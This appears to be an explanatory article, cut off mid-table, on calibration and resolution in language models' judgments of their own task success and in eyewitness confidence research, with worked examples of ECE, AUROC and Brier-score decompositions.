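# Calibration and resolution in language models' judgments of their own task success

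## What is the difference between calibrated and informative confidence?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and an agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like edit files and run commands. When an agent stops, it normally reports that the task is done. Some of these reports are wrong because the agent may have misread the request, or fixed one bug and introduced another. The user has to decide whether to accept the result or check it, and checking takes up time that the agent was supposed to save. An obvious approach is to have the agent rate its confidence in each result, and to check the results with lower ratings.

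That plan works only if the agent is less sure when it has failed than when it has succeeded. The agent's percentages do not need to be right, and the plan may not work even if they are right on average.

A task succeeds if the result meets the standard set by the user or by automatic tests. Most measures in this field require a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers have to decide which partial successes count as successes. The base rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Confidence is the probability of success that a model states, or that researchers infer from the probabilities it assigns to words, from repeated attempts at the same question or from its internal activity. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model succeeds. For example, 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence should succeed. Resolution is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

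Resolution has many names. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of ways to measure people's knowledge of their own performance, lists metacognitive sensitivity, metacognitive accuracy, type 2 sensitivity, discrimination, reliability and the confidence-accuracy correlation. Papers on language models mostly use "discrimination", though *CALIBER* (2026), which deals with confidence before and after a model reasons, uses "failure prediction". Some papers give these names different meanings. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, for example, uses "resolution" for a correlation between confidence and accuracy, and "discrimination" for the difference between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. The formulas differ, but all are meant to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

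### Two agents and a hundred tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and each succeeds on 40. Agent A reports 40% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 90% confidence on 50 tasks and succeeds on 35 of them. It reports 70% confidence on the other 50 and succeeds on 5.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated. Agent B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 80%, twice its success rate, and only 10% of the results it marks 70% succeed. Yet a user who has time to check 50 results is much better off with B. Checking the 50 that B marked 70% finds 45 of the 60 failures, and 70% of the unchecked results are good. The user only needs to know which results B marked lower, so B's percentages don't have to be accurate. A's confidence doesn't help the user choose which results to check. Checking 50 at random finds about 30 failures, and about 40% of the unchecked results are good.

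DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, observe that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but "clearly useless as a forecaster" once that frequency is known. Similarly, a user who doesn't know how often the agent fails can learn from A's first 40% that most of the work will be bad, but the next 99 repetitions add nothing.

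### Measuring the two properties

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the results into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

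Here $N$ is the number of results, $M$ is the number of bins, and $n_m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the number of results, the success rate and the average confidence in bin $m$. Agent A's results all fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 0.40, so its ECE is 0. Agent B's results are split equally between two bins, where the gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.20 and 0.60, so its ECE is 0.40.

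For resolution the common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but nobody needs the graph to understand the number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

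$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a random success and $c^{-}$ that of a random failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agent B's 40 successes and 60 failures make 2,400 pairs. In 1,575 of them (35 × 45) the success has 90% and the failure 70%. In 75 (5 × 15) it is the other way round, and the remaining 750 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. For agent A every pair is a tie, which gives exactly 0.5. Ties are common in practice too, since many language models state the same few high numbers over and over.

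ECE does not measure separation, as agent A shows. This is easiest to miss when a model usually succeeds. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE. An agent that succeeds on 97 tasks in 100 and always claims 99% confidence has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence does not help identify the three failures.

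ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors inside a bin can cancel. If an agent gives 81% confidence to tasks that succeed 71% of the time and 89% to equally many that succeed 99% of the time, a bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence and a success rate of 85%, so the measured gap is zero.

AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it uses only the order of the confidence values. B would score the same 0.81 if it wrote 51% and 50%, or 99% and 1%. Despite that score, a user who relies on B's 70% will accept results that nearly always fail. Evaluators sometimes want a measure that ignores scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC because it compares stated confidence, which is often miscalibrated, with agreement among repeated answers, which can take only a few values. AUROC also varies with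 performance on the task itself, so psychologists have developed type-2 measures that account for task difficulty.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Many papers report the Brier score as an overall measure of confidence, and a lower score is better. Agent A's 40 successes each have a squared error of 0.6² and its 60 failures each have one of 0.4², for an average of 0.24. Agent B scores 0.35. Agent A therefore scores better, even though its confidence, unlike Agent B's, does not help the user choose.

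A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) shows why. Group the results by the confidence they received. Let $P_k$ be the confidence given to group $k$, $n_k$ the size of the group, $s_k$ its success rate and $\bar{s}$ the base rate. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - s_k)^2}_{\text{reliability term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k - \bar{s})^2}_{\text{resolution term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}_{\text{uncertainty term}}$$

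Within one group, a share $s_k$ of the results are successes, each with a squared error of $(1-P_k)^2$, and the rest are failures, each with a squared error of $P_k^2$. The average squared error in the group is therefore $(P_k - s_k)^2 + s_k(1-s_k)$. The first part, averaged over the groups, is the reliability term. The second part is the variance of outcomes within the group. Averaged over the groups, it equals the total variance of outcomes, $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$, minus the resolution term, which is the variance of the groups' success rates.

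For agent A, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.24. For agent B, the reliability term is half of 0.2² plus half of 0.6², or 0.20. Its groups succeed 70% and 10% of the time, each 0.30 away from the base rate, so the resolution term is 0.30², or 0.09. B's score is therefore 0.20 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.35. B scores worse than A because the penalty for its inflated confidence is larger than the credit for separating tasks it is more likely to complete from those it is less likely to complete.

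The word "reliability" is used in different senses. Murphy's reliability term measures calibration error, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. In eyewitness research, reliability is the probability that an identification is correct, so higher is better. Fleming and Lau list it as another name for resolution.

### Why relabelling repairs calibration and adds no resolution

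Anyone with B's record can easily correct its calibration by changing its 90% labels to 70% and its original 70% labels to 10%. Each label then matches its group's success rate, so the reliability term drops to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.15. The AUROC doesn't change because the results stay in the same groups and the groups stay in the same order.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, relabelled |
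|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | 40% | 90% and 70% | 70% and 10% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

This exercise also gives Murphy's terms. Siegert proves in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability term is the score of the original forecast minus the score of the relabelled one (0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20), and that the resolution term is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the relabelled one (0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09). Agent A makes the constant base-rate forecast, so the resolution term is the amount by which B beats A after B's labels are corrected.

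No similar repair exists for A. A relabelling rule replaces each confidence value with another, and since all 100 of A's results have the same value, 40%, the rule gives successes and failures the same new value. More generally, relabelling cannot raise resolution, because the resolution term in the formula depends on the sizes and success rates of the groups, not on their labels. Renaming the groups leaves it unchanged, and merging two groups with different success rates lowers it. Raising it requires splitting a group using information about individual tasks that the confidence value does not contain, such as the result of a test or a second look at the work.

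DeGroot and Fienberg build their ranking of well-calibrated forecasters on this asymmetry. One forecaster is at least as "refined" as another if someone could produce the second's forecasts from the first's with no other input than random draws. Anyone can turn relabelled B into A by ignoring its numbers and writing 40% each time, but nobody can turn A into relabelled B. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition beyond squared error to every proper score, meaning every scoring rule under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. It also shows that being better informed improves the resolution term.

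Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the resolution term ignores direction, so a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that does not has the largest possible resolution term, even though its reliability term is the worst possible. If B swapped its two labels, its resolution term would still be 0.09 but its AUROC would fall to 0.19, and relabelling could bring that back to 0.81. A rule that reverses the order can therefore raise the AUROC, but only by recovering a separation that was already there. Rules that keep the order leave the AUROC unchanged. One example is temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities.

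### The same pattern in real models

Experiments with temperature scaling agree with the algebra. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, high enough to lower confidence on every question toward average accuracy. Expected calibration error fell, but confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

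A model in training sees the whole task, so it could in principle learn to distinguish its failures from its successes, but it may not. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier-score penalty on its stated confidence. Calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, did not rise. The model had started out using a handful of high confidence values, and it mostly changed how often it used each one until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

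People's calibration can also improve with little gain in resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practice with an image classifier. In the group that saw the classifier's original, cautious probabilities, the reliability term improved from about 0.06 to 0.04. The resolution term rose by only 0.01, not credibly more than in the groups that saw other displays. These participants most likely learned to express less confidence in all their judgments and gained little skill at telling the cells apart.

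*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a real example of the contrast between agents A and B. It compared several confidence signals on the same 842 questions, with a base rate of 28%. After calibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among the model's repeated answers. But the resolution term for agreement was twice as large (0.064 against 0.032). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate, much as A does. Agreement had the better Brier score this time (0.147 against 0.171) because its extra resolution outweighed its larger calibration error.

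Training can also make confidence more informative but less calibrated. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and to judge their own solutions. For Qwen-3-1.7B, a small model, this raised AUROC from 0.41 to 0.64. At 0.41, the untrained model was, if anything, more confident in its wrong answers. But ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.30, and the Brier score also worsened. Anyone comparing the models by ECE or Brier score alone would have chosen the untrained one, even though its confidence was less informative. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single constant, cut the trained model's ECE to 0.079, close to the 0.074 that the untrained model reached with the same correction.

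### Comparing scores across tasks and models

The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so comparing Brier scores between models that succeed at different rates can be misleading. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that higher accuracy improves the score even when confidence behaves in the same way. An agent that claims 90% on everything scores 0.49 if it succeeds on 40% of tasks and 0.17 if it succeeds on 80%. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks and always claims 95% has no resolution, yet it scores 0.05, far better than relabelled B. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) treats the uncertainty term as comparable only within one model and one dataset. Reporting the reliability and resolution terms separately is more informative than reporting only the total.

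Murphy's formula needs a sensible grouping of results. It is exact when all the results in a group have the same confidence, but when an evaluator pools a range of confidence values into one bin, its terms no longer quite add up to the score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used ten bins, and the discrepancy for stated confidence was between 0.003 and 0.006. That is negligible compared with B's 0.09, but it matters more when two signals differ by 0.01.

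The number of bins can also change a comparison. In the study of 842 questions, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins, compared with 0.037 for stated confidence. With ten bins, the two were almost equal, at 0.034 and 0.033.

Very fine grouping causes a worse problem. If an agent gives 100 tasks 100 different confidence values, every group holds one task and has a success rate of either 0 or 1. The resolution term then equals the uncertainty term, its maximum, even if the agent chose the values at random. Prati and Johari describe this problem and a solution that needs no bins. The method fits the success rate as a function of confidence, requiring only that it never falls as confidence rises, and computes the terms from the fitted curve.

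## Are confident eyewitnesses usually right?

A court deciding whether to rely on a confident eyewitness has much the same problem as a user deciding whether to rely on an agent's claim of success. Psychologists have run experiments on whether confident witnesses are right since the 1970s. For a long time most of them thought that confidence had little to do with accuracy. Many now think that a highly confident adult witness is nearly always right, provided that the police ran the lineup properly and recorded the witness's confidence immediately. Much of this change came from new ways of analysing the same kind of experiment.

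Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite surveys in which 56% of jurors, 73% of police officers and 75% of prosecutors believed that an eyewitness's confidence and accuracy go together, but only 40% of defence attorneys did. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) counts 349 convictions in the United States that DNA testing has overturned since 1989. Mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in over 70% of them, and had typically been very confident at trial. Some courts reacted by telling jurors to disregard confidence, and in 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty.

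### The mock-crime experiment

Researchers rarely know whether a witness in a real case picked the right person, so they stage crimes. Participants watch a live scene or a video of, for example, a purse snatching or a robbery at a cash machine. Later they see a lineup, usually of six or eight photographs. A target-present lineup contains the culprit and several fillers, who are innocent people who look similar. In a target-absent lineup, another similar-looking person replaces the culprit, to model cases in which the police suspect the wrong person.

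The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying the culprit is not there. The witness then rates their confidence. Researchers call witnesses who pick anyone "choosers" and the rest "non-choosers". A chooser is right only if they picked the culprit, and a non-chooser is right only if the culprit was not in the lineup.

### From correlations to calibration curves

Early researchers summarised the results with the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable (here accuracy) can only be 0 or 1. They generally found values between 0.00 and 0.20, but their analyses pooled choosers and non-choosers. In 1995, Sporer, Penrod and colleagues combined 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among choosers. Choosers are the witnesses who matter in court, since someone who rejects a lineup does not testify against the suspect.

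Pooling probably also explains why Dutch research disagreed with the rest of the field for so long. Dutch police guidelines from 2013 ruled out asking witnesses how confident they were, on the grounds that the answer was useless. Three experiments with Dutch lineup procedures had found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy, but none had analysed choosers separately, and two had small samples. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (Sauerland, Tupper and colleagues, 2023) reports a new experiment with 293 participants, which found a strong relationship for choosers and a weak one for non-choosers. It also reports a reanalysis of two of the older experiments, which found a strong relationship for choosers up to the age of 40.

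Even a correlation of 0.41 seems modest, and many later papers cited it as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Juslin, Olsson and Winman objected in 1996 that a correlation is the wrong statistic for a court. A juror knows how confident the witness was and wants to know how often witnesses with that much confidence are right. A calibration curve shows this by plotting accuracy at each level of confidence among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup.

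The two methods can give very different impressions of the same data. In an experiment that Brewer and Wells published in 2006, choosers with 0–20% confidence were right 27% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 85% of the time. Yet the correlations between confidence and accuracy were only 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people whom the witnesses had to identify.

### Perfect calibration with a low correlation

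Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose there are two sets of 200 witnesses who each pick someone from a lineup, and 140 witnesses in each set are correct. In the "narrow" set, 100 witnesses are 60% confident and 100 are 80% confident. In the "wide" set, 100 are 40% confident and 100 are completely certain. Each group is right exactly as often as its confidence implies, so both sets are perfectly calibrated.

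| | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence levels | 60% and 80% | 40% and 100% |
| Correct identifications, out of 100 each | 60 and 80 | 40 and 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.86 |

When calibration is perfect, the average outcome at each level equals the confidence, so the covariance between confidence and outcome is simply the variance of confidence. The correlation $r$ then depends only on the standard deviation of confidence, $\sigma_c$, and the share of correct identifications, $\bar{s}$:

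$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r^2 = \frac{\text{resolution term}}{\text{uncertainty term}}$$

The resolution and uncertainty terms come from Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. $r^2$ is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 0.05, for the narrow set and 0.09 / 0.21, or about 0.43, for the wide set.

Wixted and Wells conclude from the argument that under perfect calibration the relationship between confidence and accuracy "could not possibly be stronger". That is true of calibration, but resolution could be stronger. The correlation is low in the narrow set because confidence does little to separate right identifications from wrong ones. A court that trusted only the witnesses who were 80% confident would accept 20 mistakes and reject 60 correct identifications.

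Wixted and Wells give a made-up example of 30 witnesses who each pick someone from a lineup and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.36. At the highest rating 80% of the witnesses are right, and at the lowest 33%. A straight line fitted to the 30 individual results explains 13% of the variance, while a line fitted to the average accuracy at each of the five ratings explains 96%. The second line fits better because averaging removes the scatter of individual outcomes. That scatter matters in court, which has to judge an individual witness. The AUROC for these 30 witnesses works out at 0.70, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

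Still, Juslin and his colleagues were right that a low correlation is no reason to ignore a confident witness. The correlation depends on how widely confidence is spread in the sample, and there may be less spread when everyone watches the same video than there is across real crimes. The correlation also doesn't give the accuracy at any particular confidence level. In the wide set, the witnesses who are certain are always right, but a juror could not work that out from a correlation of 0.65. The old dispute was therefore partly about two different properties, since low correlations showed limited resolution across all witnesses, while calibration curves showed how accurate witnesses were at a given confidence level.

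### Counting only the suspects

Calibration curves treat every pick of a filler as an error. For the witness it is one, but the police already know that fillers are innocent, so nobody prosecutes them. In 2015 Laura Mickes introduced confidence-accuracy characteristic (CAC) analysis, which leaves the fillers out. For each level of confidence $c$,

$$\text{suspect-ID accuracy}_c = 100\% \times \frac{n\mathrm{SID}_{TP,c}}{n\mathrm{SID}_{TP,c} + n\mathrm{SID}_{TA,c}}$$

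where $n\mathrm{SID}_{TP,c}$ is the number of witnesses who picked the suspect from a target-present lineup with confidence $c$, and $n\mathrm{SID}_{TA,c}$ is the number who picked the innocent suspect from a target-absent one. Many experiments do not designate an innocent suspect. Researchers then take all the picks from target-absent lineups and divide by the number of people in the lineup, which assumes that the lineup is perfectly fair.

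This way of counting raises the figures considerably. Suppose that choosers at some confidence level are 85% accurate on a calibration curve that counts picks from target-absent lineups as the errors. In a six-person lineup, only about a sixth of those errors fall on the suspect, so the CAC figure is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15/6), or 97%. An accuracy of 27% becomes 69% in the same way. The witnesses are no more accurate, but the lineup has already exposed most of their mistakes, so confidence is needed only to judge the remaining identifications. Similarly, automatic tests can catch some of an agent's failures before anyone looks at its confidence.

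CAC accuracy also has a different chance level. If half the lineups contain the culprit, witnesses who pick at random will choose guilty and innocent suspects equally often, so chance accuracy is 50%. A CAC curve therefore does not measure calibration, and witnesses who are 10% confident and 60% accurate are not necessarily underconfident.

### The claim of near-perfect accuracy

Wixted and Wells used CAC analysis to argue that adults' first identifications are highly accurate when they are highly confident, provided that the lineup meets five "pristine" conditions:

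1. The lineup contains only one suspect, and the police know that everyone else in it is innocent.
2. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
3. The officer warns the witness that the offender might not be in the lineup.
4. The officer who runs the lineup does not know which person is the suspect, an arrangement called double-blind testing.
5. The officer takes down the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

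They reanalysed 20 sets of results from lineups designed to be fair, and found that high-confidence identifications were 95 to 100% accurate in most of them. In the 15 that used a scale from 0 to 100, suspect identifications made with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, ranging from 94.2% to 99.7%. Those made with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time. Three of the older experiments behind the 0.41 correlation gave similar figures, 97.0% and 61.4%, although their average correlation was only 0.37.

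One exception is a 2016 experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, in which highly confident witnesses were only about 86% accurate with fair lineups. Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for this. The averages also leave out how many witnesses reach each level of confidence, and resolution depends on that. If only a few witnesses are highly confident, a court can trust those few but learns much less about the others.

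### Evidence from real police lineups

By 2017, two field studies had used fair, double-blind lineups and reported witnesses' confidence. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, researchers looked at "jump-out" identifications, which are very quick and absolutely certain. Among witnesses who did not already know the suspect, 25 of 26 jump-out identifications were of the suspect, compared with about 60% of less confident identifications.

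These figures are not accuracy rates, because a suspect may be innocent. The second study, of 348 lineups in Houston in 2013, shows how researchers estimate accuracy from such figures. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, and in a fair lineup witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler. That suggests about 17 / 5, or roughly 3, of the 72 suspects were innocent, so 69 of the identifications, or 96%, were correct. A more formal model of the data gave accuracy estimates of 97% for high confidence and about 50% for low confidence.

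The estimate depends on the lineups being fair, which the researchers tested on a random sample of 30. If innocent suspects were picked three times as often as the average filler, about 10 of the 72 would be innocent and accuracy would be about 86%.

Accuracy also depends on how often the police put the culprit in the lineup. In most experiments, half of the lineups contain the culprit. At that share, 97.1% accuracy means that highly confident witnesses pick a guilty suspect about 33 times as often as an innocent one. The model's estimate of the share in Houston was 35%, which would make the same witnesses about 95% accurate. If only 10% of lineups contained the culprit, they would be about 79% accurate. This matters in practice because more than a third of US investigators in a 2011 survey thought they needed no evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

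### When the witness had a poor view

Witnesses remember a face less well if they saw it briefly, were distracted, or had to wait a long time before the lineup. Psychologists call these conditions estimator variables because the justice system can estimate their effect but cannot control them. It seems natural to distrust a confident witness who saw the culprit for only five seconds.

The experiments in the 2017 review mostly suggest that poor conditions do not make high-confidence identifications less reliable. In a study by Palmer, Brewer and colleagues (2013), overall performance fell when witnesses saw the person for 5 seconds instead of 90, or waited a week before the lineup, but high-confidence accuracy stayed the same. Other teams found much the same when the culprit carried a weapon or belonged to a different race from the witness. *The Role of Estimator Variables* also reports recent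 evidence for this pattern, but leaves open whether it holds for identifications made with lower confidence.

The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which treats recognition as a judgement about how strongly a face matches memory. A witness picks someone when the match is strong enough, and feels highly confident only when it is much stronger. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with a model in which, with high confidence, 37% of witnesses pick a guilty suspect and only 2% pick an innocent one, so highly confident picks are about 95% accurate. With low confidence, 13% pick a guilty suspect and 9% pick an innocent one, so those picks are only about 59% accurate. After a poor view, few faces match strongly, so fewer witnesses become highly confident, but those who do may be just as accurate as before.

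This works only if witnesses lower their confidence enough to offset a weaker memory, which they may not always do. In a 2014 experiment on viewing distance, which tested recognition of single faces rather than lineups, high-confidence accuracy was below 90% at every distance and fell to about 70% at the longest. Later lineup studies have also found drops in high-confidence accuracy, at distances as short as 12.5 metres and when several bad conditions coincide.

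### From averages to a single case

In *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence to diagnose the accuracy of an individual identification decision*, Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019) accept that the strong claims about eyewitness confidence hold on average. They object that police and jurors deal with one identification at a time and often cannot know whether the lineup was fair.

An average can also hide differences between witnesses. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people with weak face recognition were only about 60% accurate when they were 100% confident. If one highly confident witness in twenty were like that and the others were 99% accurate, the average would still be 97%. Confidence alone cannot identify the weak recogniser, but the same research found that confidence, decision speed and face recognition ability together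 predicted accuracy better than confidence alone.

Cases that reach trial are not typical either. Wixted and Wells give an example with 10,000 highly confident identifications, of which 98% are correct. Suppose that all 200 innocent suspects go to trial, while 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty. The trials then involve 200 innocent defendants and 294 guilty ones. Based on the identification alone, a defendant at trial has about a 40% chance of being innocent, even though only 2% of the original identifications were wrong. The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows why an expert witness should not simply quote the laboratory figure to a jury.

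Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, used a 2011 survey of 619 law enforcement agencies to examine how often American police meet the pristine conditions. Most agencies (83.9%) warned witnesses that the culprit might be absent, and 69.1% allowed only one suspect per lineup. When a witness made an identification, officers documented the witness's confidence 76.2% of the time, but only about 31% of photo lineups were double-blind. Many real lineups therefore meet only some of the conditions, and it is unclear what a court should conclude from them.

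Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, reply that confidence can be informative even when conditions are not pristine. Evidence that confidence is informative under pristine conditions does not show that it is informative only then. In one experiment, suspect identifications were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses heard the warning that the culprit might be absent. Mickes and colleagues worry that jurors who look for procedural flaws will ignore how sure the witness was, which is more useful evidence. Their reply is fair for conditions that make little difference, but weaker for unfair lineups, where they accept that the most confident witnesses are less accurate.

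Researchers also disagree about what the DNA exonerations show. Wixted and Wells, citing Brandon Garrett's 2011 review of the trials, write that most of the people wrongly identified by eyewitnesses were first identified with low confidence. Garrett co-wrote *Convicting with confidence?*, which disputes this reading. In 34 of the 161 trials with surviving records (21%), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64 (40%), they had first picked someone else or nobody. But the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases, so nobody knows how many of the mistaken witnesses were confident from the start. Both sides agree that low confidence at the first identification is a serious warning sign.

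### A theft in virtual reality

Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) ran one of the hardest tests so far in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. They showed a theft through a virtual reality headset to 1,055 people: 485 children aged 5 to 8, 357 aged 9 to 13, and 213 adults aged 18 to 35. Participants seemed to be standing in a park, where two men approached a woman on a bench, grabbed her bags and ran. The culprits were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw two six-person lineups, one with a culprit and one without, and rated each decision on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure".

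Memory was poor in every group, even after the longer view. Participants picked the culprit from only 12 to 24% of lineups that contained him. Children who were very sure were about 56% accurate by CAC analysis, barely above chance, though the older children reached about 70%. An earlier study by Winsor and colleagues (2021), in which children had good viewing conditions, found 87 to 97% accuracy.

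The adults picked someone with the highest confidence only eight times. All eight picks were fillers, but eight is too few to estimate accuracy at that level. The CAC formula gives an accuracy of about 73% for adults who were "sure", the next level down, and 68% for those who were "unsure", so confidence barely separated right picks from wrong ones.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the claim of near-perfect accuracy failed for both children and adults. The evidence about children is strong, but the 2017 claim was about adults, and the adult result is harder to interpret. Adults with weak memories rarely said they were very sure, as defenders of eyewitness confidence would predict, but all eight picks they were very sure about were wrong.

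Mickes and Wixted have since accepted that there must be "some low level of discriminability" at which the relationship breaks down, but they have not said where that level is. Moore and colleagues object that this gives courts little guidance, because nobody can measure how well a real witness remembers the culprit's face.

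## What makes an eyewitness's confidence uninformative?

Anything that changes a witness's confidence without improving their memory can harm calibration or resolution. Raising every witness's confidence equally harms calibration, but a court could allow for this if it knew the size of the increase. Resolution suffers when confidence rises more in mistaken witnesses, because they then sound more like accurate ones, and adjusting the confidence ratings afterwards cannot restore the lost distinction. Many experiments cannot distinguish these two effects because every witness in them was mistaken.

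### Feedback after the identification

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield introduced the experiment that most later feedback studies have copied. Participants watched a crime and then picked someone from a lineup that did not include the culprit, so every identification was wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect", and said nothing to others. All of them then answered questions about the identification, including how confident they had been when they made it.

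Witnesses who heard the comment remembered being much more confident, even though that question was about a moment before they heard it. Most denied that the comment had influenced them, but Wixted and Wells report that those who denied it were influenced just as much as those who admitted it.

*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined experiments with about 7,000 participants from North America, Europe and Australia. Telling mistaken witnesses that they were right raised their confidence by about one standard deviation. Slides from the US National Academies list smaller effects on witnesses' reports of how good their view was (0.58 standard deviations) and how closely they paid attention (0.48). A jury might treat a good view and close attention as independent support for a confident identification, even though the same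 remark had inflated all three. An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), found that telling witnesses they were wrong had a smaller effect. The US National Science Foundation describes experiments in which feedback still distorted witnesses' reports when it was delayed by 48 hours.

Accurate witnesses also become more confident after a confirming comment, but less so than mistaken ones, so feedback harms resolution as well as calibration. As a made-up example, suppose that confidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, and that accurate witnesses are on average one standard deviation more confident than mistaken ones. The AUROC is then 0.76. If feedback raises everyone's confidence by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays at 0.76, provided that nobody reaches the top of the scale. If it raises mistaken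 witnesses' confidence by one standard deviation and accurate witnesses' confidence by half that, the AUROC falls to 0.64.

*Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extends the finding to 134 witnesses of real crimes in the United Kingdom. Witnesses who had picked the suspect and those who had picked a filler differed reliably in their answers to several questions before they learned which they had picked. Officers could therefore have recorded useful information before giving any feedback.

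In 1977 the US Supreme Court told lower courts to consider how certain a witness was at the time of the identification. If the police did not write this down, a court cannot recover it by asking the witness later, because feedback distorts the witness's memory of how certain they were.

### Why feedback affects guesses most

In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) used feedback to test a mathematical model of lineup decisions. They showed 1,565 people a video of four football fans assaulting a man, followed by four six-person lineups, two with a culprit and two without. After each decision, participants read either "You did very well! This matches what most people answered" or a message that most people had given a different answer. The researchers assigned these messages at random, regardless of accuracy. Participants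 then rated their confidence from 0 to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 70% as high.

The published counts show what happened to identifications of suspects:

| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit identifications made with high confidence | 242 of 618 (39%) | 375 of 623 (60%) |
| Innocent-suspect identifications made with high confidence | 35 of 197 (18%) | 109 of 220 (50%) |
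| Accuracy of high-confidence suspect identifications | 87% | 77% |
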